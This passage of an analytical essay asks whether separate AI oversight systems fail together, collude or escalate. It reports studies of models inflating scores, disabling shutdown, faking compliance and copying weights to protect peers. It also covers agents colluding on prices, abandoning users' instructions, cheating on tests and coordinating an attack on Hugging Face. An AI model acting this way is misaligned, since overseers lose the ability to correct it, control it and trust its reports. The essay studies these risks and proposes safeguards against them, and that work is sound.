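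An adaptive adversary makes the guardians' failures more correlated. Someone who finds a cover story that gets past one guardian will try it on the others, and if the model's weights are public, they can test the story on a private copy first.

### Hard questions or similar models?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, challenge the evidence that models agree too much. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study with Kim. Any such claim compares observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models. Under the usual baseline, two models with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ will both be right or both be wrong on a fraction *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) of questions. This treats every question as equally hard. If some questions are harder than others, even independent models will tend to succeed and fail together.

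When some threats are harder to detect than others, two monitors can miss the same ones far more often than expected, even if they share no model. Suppose 10% of threats are well disguised, and two unrelated monitors each miss 41% of those but only 1% of the rest. Each monitor misses 5% of threats overall, and both miss the same threat 1.7% of the time. That is nearly seven times the 0.25% found by multiplying their overall miss rates, and the correlation between their misses is 0.3.

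Jo and colleagues reanalysed the Helm and Hugging Face data with a method from psychological testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had checked whether difficulty affected agreement and found models only slightly more similar on harder questions. But Jo and colleagues' approach can account for far more of the agreement because it estimates the difficulty of every answer option from the models' own responses.

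The method can miss similarities that every model in a set shares. If all the models have the same blind spot, the method finds a question that they all get wrong and classifies it as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the correlations between them nearly vanished. The correlations reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. The same thing happened with 40 similar programs that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

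Jo and colleagues could not settle which explanation was right for Helm. The Hugging Face models were more varied and fell into two clusters, which seemed to match who had built the models and did not match strengths in particular subjects. They concluded that the Hugging Face models have some excess similarity.

The dispute affects how a guardian's operators should respond to missed threats, but not how many get through. In the example above, both monitors miss 1.7% whatever the reason. If the threats are hard for everyone to detect, a monitor from another supplier will miss them too, and the money would be better spent on detection research. If the shared model has a blind spot, a different model may catch them. An auditor who tests only the three guardians cannot tell which explanation is right, and would have to give the same test cases to unrelated models and to human experts.

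An opponent would favor well-disguised threats over an average mix. If it sent only well-disguised ones, 17% would get past both monitors, even though the monitors were unrelated.

### A fondness for owls

Guardians adapted from the same model inherit its habits unless further training removes them. Experiments that began in 2025 suggest that a habit one guardian acquires later could also spread to the others.

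Alex Cloud and colleagues called the effect subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the numbers alone. The student came to prefer owls. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers, but it occurred mainly when the teacher and the student started as the same model.

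*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. While a model works, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Telling it to love cats shifts that state in a particular direction, which slightly changes everything it writes, including number sequences. A student that learns to imitate those sequences acquires nearly the same shift, and with it the preference. When Blank and colleagues cancelled the shift in the teacher, students trained on its sequences acquired almost none of the preference. When they cancelled it in a trained student, more than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared. Other models represent concepts differently, so a student built on a different model picks up little from the traces that the shift leaves in the teacher's sequences.

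The effect is fragile. To save money, developers often use a training method called LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Blank and colleagues also saw no effect when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on context. In one of Nief and Fu's tests, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers when it saw the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them. It is unclear whether these results apply to commercial products, because Cloud's team also found the effect through OpenAI's training service, whose methods are not public.

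More recently, *Beyond Owls* (2026) reported that, besides favourite animals, unrelated-looking data can pass on new abilities, backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off) and a tendency to cheat in a test of whether models hack their surroundings. More complex kinds of misalignment remain untested, and real training sets are probably larger and more varied than the experimental ones.

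*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports an exception to the need for a common starting model. The experimenters used preference data, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better. They selected training pairs by measuring how much more strongly a teacher favoured the better answer when told to flatter users. Students built on different models from the teacher's then became more flattering, and a similar selection made them more misaligned. If one guardian helped choose another's training examples, its habits might therefore spread even if the two came from different suppliers.

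In all these experiments, the student had to train on the teacher's output or on data chosen with the teacher's help, so the responder would not pick up the monitor's habits just by reading its alerts. The danger comes when operators use one guardian's past decisions to train the next version of another, which they might do because the decisions are free, relevant and already labelled. Removing sensitive content from the decisions before training would not help, because the trait is not in the content.

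### Models that protect other models

The disposition that would matter most is a reluctance to report or shut down another guardian. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Each model had to evaluate another AI agent or manage the server that held that agent's weights (the numbers that make up a model). It had a company file or a stored memory describing how well the two had worked together, but no instructions to protect the other agent.

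In one scenario, grading the other agent honestly under the company's rules would give it a C and lead to its shutdown. In another, the model had to save recent files from a server that was about to shut down, and the other agent's weights were too old to qualify. All eight models sometimes protected the other agent by inflating scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism, pretending to comply while under observation, or copying the weights elsewhere. They did this more often for agents that had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99%, but also for uncooperative ones.

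Artificial scenarios can produce this kind of result by accident. In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers traced earlier findings of self-preservation largely to prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation study, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the study's prompts did not mention protecting peers. This only partly answers the objection, because a file that rates a colleague's trustworthiness at 9.5 out of 10 still strongly hints to the model that the relationship matters.

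A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team reran Gemini with the same set-up and also got different results, possibly because Google had changed the product. A guardian's auditors would have the same difficulty reproducing results if the supplier could update the model without telling them.

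The replicators then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models they tried protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. So the behaviour may be closer to a reluctance to get any colleague dismissed, and doesn't look like loyalty among machines.

This is only mildly reassuring about guardians. Suppose an inspector asks the compute monitor about the responder's hardware, after the two systems have worked well together in years of joint exercises. If the monitor understates its answer, the inspector is misled, even if the monitor would have done the same for a person. Some Claude models openly refused to take part in a shutdown, which also obstructs the operators, but at least they know something is wrong.

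Further training may change the form of protective behaviour without reducing it. The replication tracked one small open model through three stages of training. The combined rate of protective behaviour barely changed, but the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of pretending to comply rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. Developers who tested only for copied weights would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

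### Is this a hidden common objective?

The evidence so far does not show a secret plan shared by guardians built on the same model. Models can make correlated mistakes without sharing a goal, and the traits in the subliminal learning experiments are mostly simple preferences that transfer imprecisely. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined 30 traits each for cities, animals and colours, and found that related traits spread together. A student model often picked up a similar preference more strongly than the one its teacher had. Three guardians trained this way might lean in roughly the same direction, but a secret plan would require them to agree on something more exact.

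Peer-preservation comes closer, because the models put an outcome that nobody had assigned above the job they had been given. But what each model protects depends on which other model it is dealing with. The monitor would protect the responder and the responder would protect the screener, without all three working towards a single outcome. In the replication, more reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, which would be unexpected if those two models held the objective firmly.

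Sharing the same disposition could still have some of the effects of a pact among the three guardians. If each is lenient about the others, none of them reports the others' faults to their operators, the same outcome that the guardians reached by calculation in the repeated game. A guardian could then exceed its mandate for a long time with no warning from the other two. Leniency alone would not let the guardians carry out a joint plan. They would also have to coordinate, as some AI agents have done in practice.

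Researchers could test for a common objective more directly by giving several copies of one model different jobs and checking whether they all accept lower scores to bring about the same result outside those jobs. They would then repeat the test with unrelated models. If copies protected one another more than they protected unrelated models, that would be evidence that sharing a model matters in itself. The replication varied the colleague's record and whether it was human, but not which model it ran on.

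### Buying from different suppliers

The obvious remedy is to build each guardian on a different developer's model. This should work fairly well against subliminal learning, which usually fails between unrelated models. It is less promising against peer-preservation, since the eight models that showed it came from six developers. It may do little to prevent shared mistakes, because Kim and colleagues found that accurate models from different companies still make similar ones. Varying the architecture may not help much either. Goel and colleagues studied models that use an architecture called Mamba instead of the usual one, and concluded that this may not be enough to make their mistakes more diverse.

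Asking many models and taking the majority answer has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98% of questions, although with so many models some of those answers must have been lucky. If any one guardian could hold an order, the system could benefit even when only one model is right, but it would also raise more false alarms.

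Other measures are cheaper than a new supplier:

- Operators can refuse to train one guardian on another's output.
- When the monitor checks the responder's hardware, its operators can remove the responder's name and record, since models were more protective of colleagues with a good history.
- Auditors can look for inherited traits. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), researchers examined only the changes that training had made to a student's weights. For all six of the main traits they tested, their method ranked the right word in the top ten out of 12,688.
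- Buyers can give two models the same difficult test. If the models nearly always choose the same wrong answers, as the Google and Writer models did, one may be a version of the other under a different name.

The small number of strong models limits how far any government can separate its guardians. Of the six developers in the peer-preservation study, three are American and three are Chinese. A Western government that excluded Chinese suppliers from security work would have three left, one for each guardian. It could add a few others, such as Meta or Mistral, if it accepted somewhat weaker models, but that would hardly be enough for several independent screeners, monitors and responders. Drexler's condition that systems should have different histories is hard to meet with only half a dozen suppliers, especially if they train on much of the same public text.

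A second monitor does not have to be a frontier model, however. Suppose the first misses 5% of threats. Adding another that also misses 5%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, leaves 2.6% undetected. Adding one that misses 20%, but independently of the first, leaves only 1%. The weaker monitor could be a list of known DNA sequences, a small detector trained from scratch, or a human expert. None of these would be completely independent, because some threats are hard for any monitor to detect. But a forged letter from a university would not affect a check against a list of sequences, and an expert who telephones the university may find out that nobody there wrote it.

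## Can separate systems come to act as one?

Even guardians built on unrelated models could behave like a single system if they learned to cooperate. Each could keep its own objective but agree to pursue it in a way that also helps another guardian. An old result in economics describes such agreements.

### A trade between two guardians

Suppose the compute monitor's logs would help the biosecurity screener spot customers who are designing organisms, and the screener's alerts would help the monitor choose which training runs to examine. Each system's score is the number of serious cases it finds in a year. Preparing material for the other system takes computing time, so the results depend on who does more of it:

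| Arrangement | Cases the monitor finds | Cases the screener finds |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 10 | 10 |
| The screener does most of the preparation | 20 | 12 |
| Even trade | 17 | 17 |
| The monitor does most of the preparation | 12 | 20 |

Both guardians do better with any of the trades than without one. Once they have settled on a trade, neither can gain by switching to another unless the other guardian loses. Economists call such an outcome Pareto optimal. If the attainable outcomes also form a convex set, there is some weight *w* between 0 and 1 for which the pair's behaviour achieves the highest attainable value of:

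*w* × (monitor's score) + (1 − *w*) × (screener's score)

The set of attainable outcomes is convex if every average of two attainable outcomes is also attainable. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) ensures this by letting an agent choose at random between two policies before it starts. On a graph with the monitor's score on one axis and the screener's on the other, the attainable outcomes then fill a region with no dents, and a Pareto-optimal outcome lies on its upper right edge. A straight line can touch the region at that outcome without cutting into it. The line's slope gives the weights, and no attainable outcome has a higher weighted sum because none lies beyond the line.

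In the table, the even trade has the highest weighted sum for any *w* between 0.375 and 0.625. With a *w* of 0.7, the arrangement that favours the monitor is best, scoring 17.6 against 17 for the even trade. A pair that settles on that arrangement behaves as if one illegal training run mattered at least one and two-thirds times as much as one dangerous DNA order.

To see why convexity matters, suppose the even trade produced only 15 cases each. No weights would select it, since one of the lopsided trades would always score at least 16. But the guardians could average 16 cases each by alternating between the lopsided trades, so the even trade would no longer be Pareto optimal.

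By trading, the guardians set how much weight training runs get relative to DNA orders, which no legislature has decided. Together they also use both sets of records to pursue both threats, an unauthorised mandate that is wider than either guardian's own.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) shows that when each party's actions add separately to everyone's scores, the parties must all maximise the same weighted sum of those scores to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. If the screener and the monitor did this, the screener would choose which orders to examine partly for their value to the monitor. An auditor could check for this by seeing whether the screener skips dangerous orders it could have caught and instead examines cases that help only the monitor.

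The theorem leaves open how to choose the weights. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues that power inevitably determines them, whatever people think is fair. An extreme version appears in *values handshakes*, where superintelligences would avoid a war by merging into one system that holds both sets of values in proportion to each side's strength. A guardian's power would mostly depend on how well it could do without the deal. If the screener badly needs the compute logs and the monitor hardly needs the alerts, the monitor will get better terms, even if the public worries more about pandemics.

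The result is less alarming than it may sound, because it applies to any efficient cooperation, including cooperation that a legislature designs. A ministry that ordered the even trade would also be setting weights, and it could publish them. The sum of two bounded objectives is also bounded, so if both guardians' objectives cover only this year's cases, the theorem is no reason to think the pair will try to survive or acquire resources.

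### What spoils the bargain

Guardians that coordinate badly do not maximise any weighted sum. The "no trade" row is worse than the even trade whatever the weights are. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that bad coordination is still common. In one test, four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other Claude models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Guardians divided by function are in much the same position as these groups, and their operators could use such results to argue for giving everything to one system.

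Private information can also prevent a deal. The screener knows better than the monitor how good its own alerts are, so it can exaggerate, and the monitor may turn down a trade that would have helped both. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay cites political scientist James Fearon's similar point that two states with perfect information should always prefer negotiating to fighting. Without that information, they may fight over something they could have settled.

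A bargain also needs enforcement. If the monitor sends its logs on Monday and the screener is due to send alerts on Friday, the screener may not follow through, because it already has the logs. Repeated dealings can solve this problem, just as they can sustain silence about each other's faults. Software that releases both files at once can also solve it. Designers who want to keep guardians separate could therefore deny them any means of making binding agreements, but the operators would then also lose the benefits of legitimate trades.

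Disagreement about the facts changes the result, because the weights then have to shift towards the person whose predictions come true. Critch and Russell imagine a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer this policy to an even split. A robot that applied fixed weights after seeing the cake could not carry it out.

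Suppose the monitor assigns a 60% chance to the next serious plot showing up in compute records, and the screener assigns 20%. If the plot does show up there, an efficient agreement between them would triple the monitor's weight relative to the screener's. The pair's priorities would change with every incident, without a vote or a new negotiation. Critch and Russell assume that each party knows the other's beliefs, but real guardians might not.

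### Agents with conflicting instructions

Agents can reach deals without anyone setting up a negotiation. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods in a simulated market and instructed each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Customers faced something close to a single seller, even though the agents had separate objectives. In a different game, however, agents that could talk to one another all betrayed their partners at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score.

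Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to bargaining over mandates. Three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. They usually started by sabotaging one another. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, and in several the agents held a contest to see which version ran best. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust had looked for tests that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust.

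That was better than continued sabotage, and the users might have agreed to it if asked. But the agents made up their own rule to resolve a conflict between their instructions, then treated that rule as binding. If the monitor and the screener needed the same computers during an emergency, they could settle it the same way, and their operators might find out only afterwards.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, looked for collusion among agents that were supposed to cooperate as a group on tasks such as assigning software repairs or transferring hospital patients. They gave two of the agents a secret channel without telling them to misuse it. They measured how far the pair's actions departed from the group's interests, and had another model judge the conversations. Most of the 19 models showed some collusion. But in one example from the paper, an agent suggests that the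 two avoid duplicating work, as a good colleague would. The researchers also often found "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to favour themselves and then didn't. An auditor who only read the guardians' messages could therefore raise many false alarms, and would miss any collusion without messages, as in Anthropic's market.

### Twelve hundred agents in July

The best-documented case of unplanned coordination, outside experiments designed to study it, happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined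 an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety organisation.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. The investigators examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 of them were trying to learn how the test scored their work. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An AI system classified these motives, and the investigators had little time to check its classifications.

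The agents divided the labour without any person organising it. Some searched for weaknesses, while others built shared tools or gave out assignments. They developed conventions for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. One agent, which had a large budget left and had inherited an earlier agent's notes, sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to it. Nobody had appointed this coordinator, and its only power over the others was that they tended to do what it asked.

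Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. The group's recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets, and put pressure on some that thought their own tasks were already lost. The theory predicts roughly this for an efficient group, since the group loses least by diverting an agent with little left to gain. Among guardians, that would be one with nothing to do, such as the screener in a year without biological alarms. But the July agents mostly helped without bargaining for anything in return, which looks more like an inherited disposition than a trade. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the unauthorised communication to earlier training in which agents had learned to work together on common tasks.

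The agents were far from unified. OpenAI describes agents that got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause, and a few that called the attack unethical and left. One agent hesitated because its instructions did not cover attacking an outside company. Within six minutes, another agent told it to go ahead, and it treated the message as authorisation. Guardians could make the same mistake if messages from other guardians arrive in the same form as their operators' orders. Requiring operators to sign their orders would help, as long as the guardians check the signatures.

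Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% took part in it. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none that told one. Drexler hopes that one honest critic can expose a plot, but this depends on the critic having somebody to tell and a reason to tell them.

The incident is weak evidence about guardians with different duties. About 95% of the agents were copies of one research model, all were taking the same test, and OpenAI had left out many of its usual safeguards. In a later evaluation based on that test, using the instructions and software of OpenAI's public product could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A DNA-order screener also has much less reason to help the monitor succeed than these agents had to help each other.

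Although they did not all have the same target, they shared an interest in how the test was scored. If one inspection office evaluated all three guardians, and their training depended on its reports, the guardians too would share an interest in understanding and influencing that office. Using a different inspector for each guardian would weaken this shared interest, but then no inspector would see how the guardians behave together.

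### How one violation becomes many

Agents can also grow more alike by copying one another, without a plan or a common goal. Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 2026). Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and required agents to stop and report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code designed to pass the faulty test anyway.

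When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of earlier submissions, each automatically labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A third of the agents in teams cheated even in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions explaining that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests.

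Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats also cheated. A note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The timing of warnings mattered more. After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

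Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. Over four rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents.

The effect had limits. On a second problem in these networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. When agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% for agents that had not seen an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most experiments used a single OpenAI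 model, all used programming problems, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat.

The guardians' log of past decisions could have the same effect as this file. Suppose the responder cuts off a data centre without the required approval, the attack stops, and the log records the action as a success. The screener cannot disconnect anything, but it might copy the practice of acting before approval. Nobody has tested whether violations spread between agents with different jobs. Operators could reduce the risk by keeping each guardian's log from the others and by labelling an action a success only after a person has checked that it was lawful.

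Objectives can also spread between systems, although copying a method does not give two systems the same objective. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, put one agent that had been given a cause into a team of six writing software. The causes ranged from protecting whales to AI supremacy. In some runs, the other agents dropped their work, took up the cause and recorded it in their memory files. Harmful causes spread less easily than harmless ones, and several models, including GPT-5.4, resisted AI supremacy completely. Agents with a short warning in their instructions almost never took up a cause. Papadopoulos and colleagues concluded that the danger was "real but currently limited".

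They also tried a layout in which the first agent could reach only one teammate, which would have to pass the cause on to the others. Few of the others adopted the cause. This result supports sending messages between guardians only through the duty officer.

### The dispatcher

Some coordination would be official from the start, because guardians would share investigators, computers or money. When Anthropic had agents run jobs on a shared system with limited capacity and nobody managing it, the agents flooded it with requests. In one run they submitted 2.4 million, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for software developers, recommends starting with the simplest arrangement that could work. For three guardians that share a team of investigators, this is probably a dispatcher, a person or program that ranks all the alerts and decides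 which ones to investigate.

Suppose three guardians each send 100 alerts a day, and investigators can follow up 60 of the 300. For each guardian, the chance that an alert is real varies evenly from 0 to 1%. The dispatcher multiplies that chance by a weight for how bad the threat would be, and sends investigators to the 60 alerts with the highest results.

| Weight on compute threats | Compute alerts followed up | DNA alerts followed up | Attack alerts followed up |
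|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Double | 52 | 4 | 4 |
| Triple | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling one number cuts follow-up of DNA alerts by 80%, and tripling it ends follow-up altogether. The screener still has the same mandate, data and power to hold a parcel, but nobody investigates what it finds. The dispatcher, like the duty officer, cannot act against a threat itself, but it decides how much society does about each kind of catastrophe, so in practice it has a general mandate, whatever its official role.

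The guardians would also adapt to the dispatcher. If it keeps ignoring DNA alerts, the screener's operators will want to produce alerts it won't ignore, perhaps by flagging customers who also rent a lot of processors. The dispatcher might start requesting such alerts, since it receives what all three guardians send and can tell what is missing. After a few years, each guardian could be collecting what is useful to the dispatcher, which may differ from what lawmakers created that guardian to collect.

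An official dispatcher is still easier to control than a private bargain between guardians, because somebody can write down its weights and a legislature can vote on them. If the dispatcher is a general AI model, the weights may not exist as numbers. Auditors could estimate them by giving the model pairs of invented alerts and recording which it ranks higher, but they would have to repeat the test after every update.

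A quota would limit the damage from a bad weight. If each guardian were guaranteed 15 follow-ups a day, the dispatcher would control only the remaining 15, and even a tripled weight would leave the screener and the responder with 15 each. During a real wave of attacks on computer networks, however, 30 of the 60 investigations would still go to other threats. The operators would want permission to suspend the quota in an emergency, and the dispatcher, which sees all the alerts, would probably advise them on whether an emergency had begun.

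## Can automated defences escalate against one another?

An apparent wave of attacks could also be the guardians reacting to one another. Suppose the threat responder finds malware in a data centre and disconnects the site from the network. The compute monitor then stops receiving data from the site's chips. A developer hiding an illegal training run would cut off the same data, so the monitor raises an alarm for possible evasion. The responder's rules count such an alarm as a sign that an attack is spreading, so it disconnects the company's other data centres. The monitor then loses their data too and raises more alarms.

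Both systems act within their mandates, and neither has a hostile aim, but they can still escalate, with each system's defensive step provoking a stronger step from the other. Scholars of international relations call the underlying problem the security dilemma. When one state fortifies its border to feel safer, its neighbour feels less safe and arms itself. Diplomats usually have days to ask what a move meant, whereas two automated systems could go through dozens of moves before anyone had read the first alert.

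### Why testing pairs is not enough

A simple model shows how the number of systems matters. Each system has an alert level, and in each round it sets that level by the same rule:

next level = 1 + 0.4 × (sum of the other systems' last levels)

If *n* systems are all at level *x*, they stop changing when *x* = 1 + 0.4(*n* − 1)*x*. Two systems settle at about 1.7 and three settle at 5. With four, each system responds to the other three, so a rise of one level in every system causes a further rise of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 in the next round, and the levels grow without limit. In the table, every system starts at level 1.

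| Round | Two systems | Three systems | Four systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 32 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 225 |

If an engineer tested the four systems in pairs and then in threes, all six pairs and all four groups of three would be stable. The only warning would be that adding a third system tripled the level at which the systems settled.

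More generally, if each of *n* systems responds to each of the others with strength *a*, the group is stable only when *a*(*n* − 1) is below 1. Three systems are stable at any strength below a half, but ten are stable only below a ninth. The fourth system could be something other than a guardian, such as a neighbouring country's threat responder or a bank's security software that reacts to the same disconnections. The people who built the first three might not know it was there.

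Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist, used similar equations in the 1930s to describe arms races. The equations leave out a lot, including that real systems respond more to some signals than to others and that their operators may correct them after a false alarm. A real alert level also cannot rise forever, because each guardian eventually reaches the strongest action its mandate allows. If that is level 10, the four systems reach it in the sixth round. Narrow authority to act therefore limits the damage even when nobody can prevent the escalation. The length of a round matters just as much, because there is plenty of time for a telephone call if six rounds take six days, but not if they take six seconds.

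### The crash of 6 May 2010

Automated systems have already driven one another in this way on financial markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then recovered in about half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report by the two federal market regulators. That account begins with a mutual fund that wanted to sell E-minis, futures contracts worth about $50,000 each that track an index of 500 large American companies.

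| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 of them, and prices fall rapidly |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy are below 1% of their level at the start of the day, and the exchange's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, prices steady, and the contract soon begins to recover |
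| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The contract is almost back where it started |

The fund had set its program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers hold a contract for only moments before selling it. Their trading raised the volume, which made the program sell more. According to the official report, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before the pause but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

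None of this required a malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash with the three previous days and found that high-frequency traders had responded to price changes in the same way throughout. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the fund's sales.

The fund's share of the blame is still disputed. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program only waited for buyers and never pushed the price down, but a later study found that about half of the program's orders were to sell immediately. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to placing fake orders on the same market, and American authorities accused him of contributing to the crash. Manipulation would be the more worrying explanation for guardians, because an adaptive adversary could set off an escalation on purpose.

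The exchange's software triggered the pause automatically when the next trades would have moved the price by more than a fixed limit of six index points. For five seconds, traders could place or cancel orders but no trade could go through, and enough buyers returned for prices to rise. The pause interrupted the feedback between the programs without changing any of them. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 as prices rose.

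Share prices took longer to recover. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some companies, but orders for their shares then went to exchanges that had not. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, notes that shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures market reopened. CME had an interest in showing that its pause worked better, but the official report also describes share prices falling further while the futures recovered.

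### Language models in simulated crises

Unlike trading programs, which follow fixed rules, guardians built on general models would have to interpret one another's moves. The closest experiments are in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which simulated eight imaginary countries, all controlled by copies of one language model. Over 14 turns, each copy chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. Most of the five models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated even when the scenario began without a conflict. The models tended to enter arms races, which in rare cases ended in a nuclear strike.

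Those models are long out of date. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games between two nuclear powers, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight available kinds of concession, which ranged from a minor one to surrender.

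A model could recognise an escalation and still continue it. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 warned that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a planned first strike, and stepped back. In another, against a copy of itself, it described "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then chose a large nuclear campaign, citing the risk that rivals would see retreat as weakness. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the 2024 study, is quoted in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* as saying, "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation."

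The results depended heavily on the setting. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns of an alliance crisis without going beyond nuclear signalling, even though one of them was slowly losing territory. GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons in games with no deadline but always did in games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. Guardians would often face deadlines, since an attack may do its damage within minutes.

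The design of Payne's games also encouraged escalation, because more forceful actions won territory. The online critique *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that random accidents could only make an action more aggressive. The 46 accidents turned two lesser moves by GPT-5.2 into full nuclear war, and only one of the three full nuclear wars was a model's own choice. The critique adds that even the most aggressive model chose tactical strikes or stronger actions in at most 11% of its actions, which gives a very different impression from 95% of games. Still, the accidents reproduced one real difficulty, since only the side that had an accident knew it was one. Similarly, the compute monitor cannot tell a broken cable from a deliberate disconnection.

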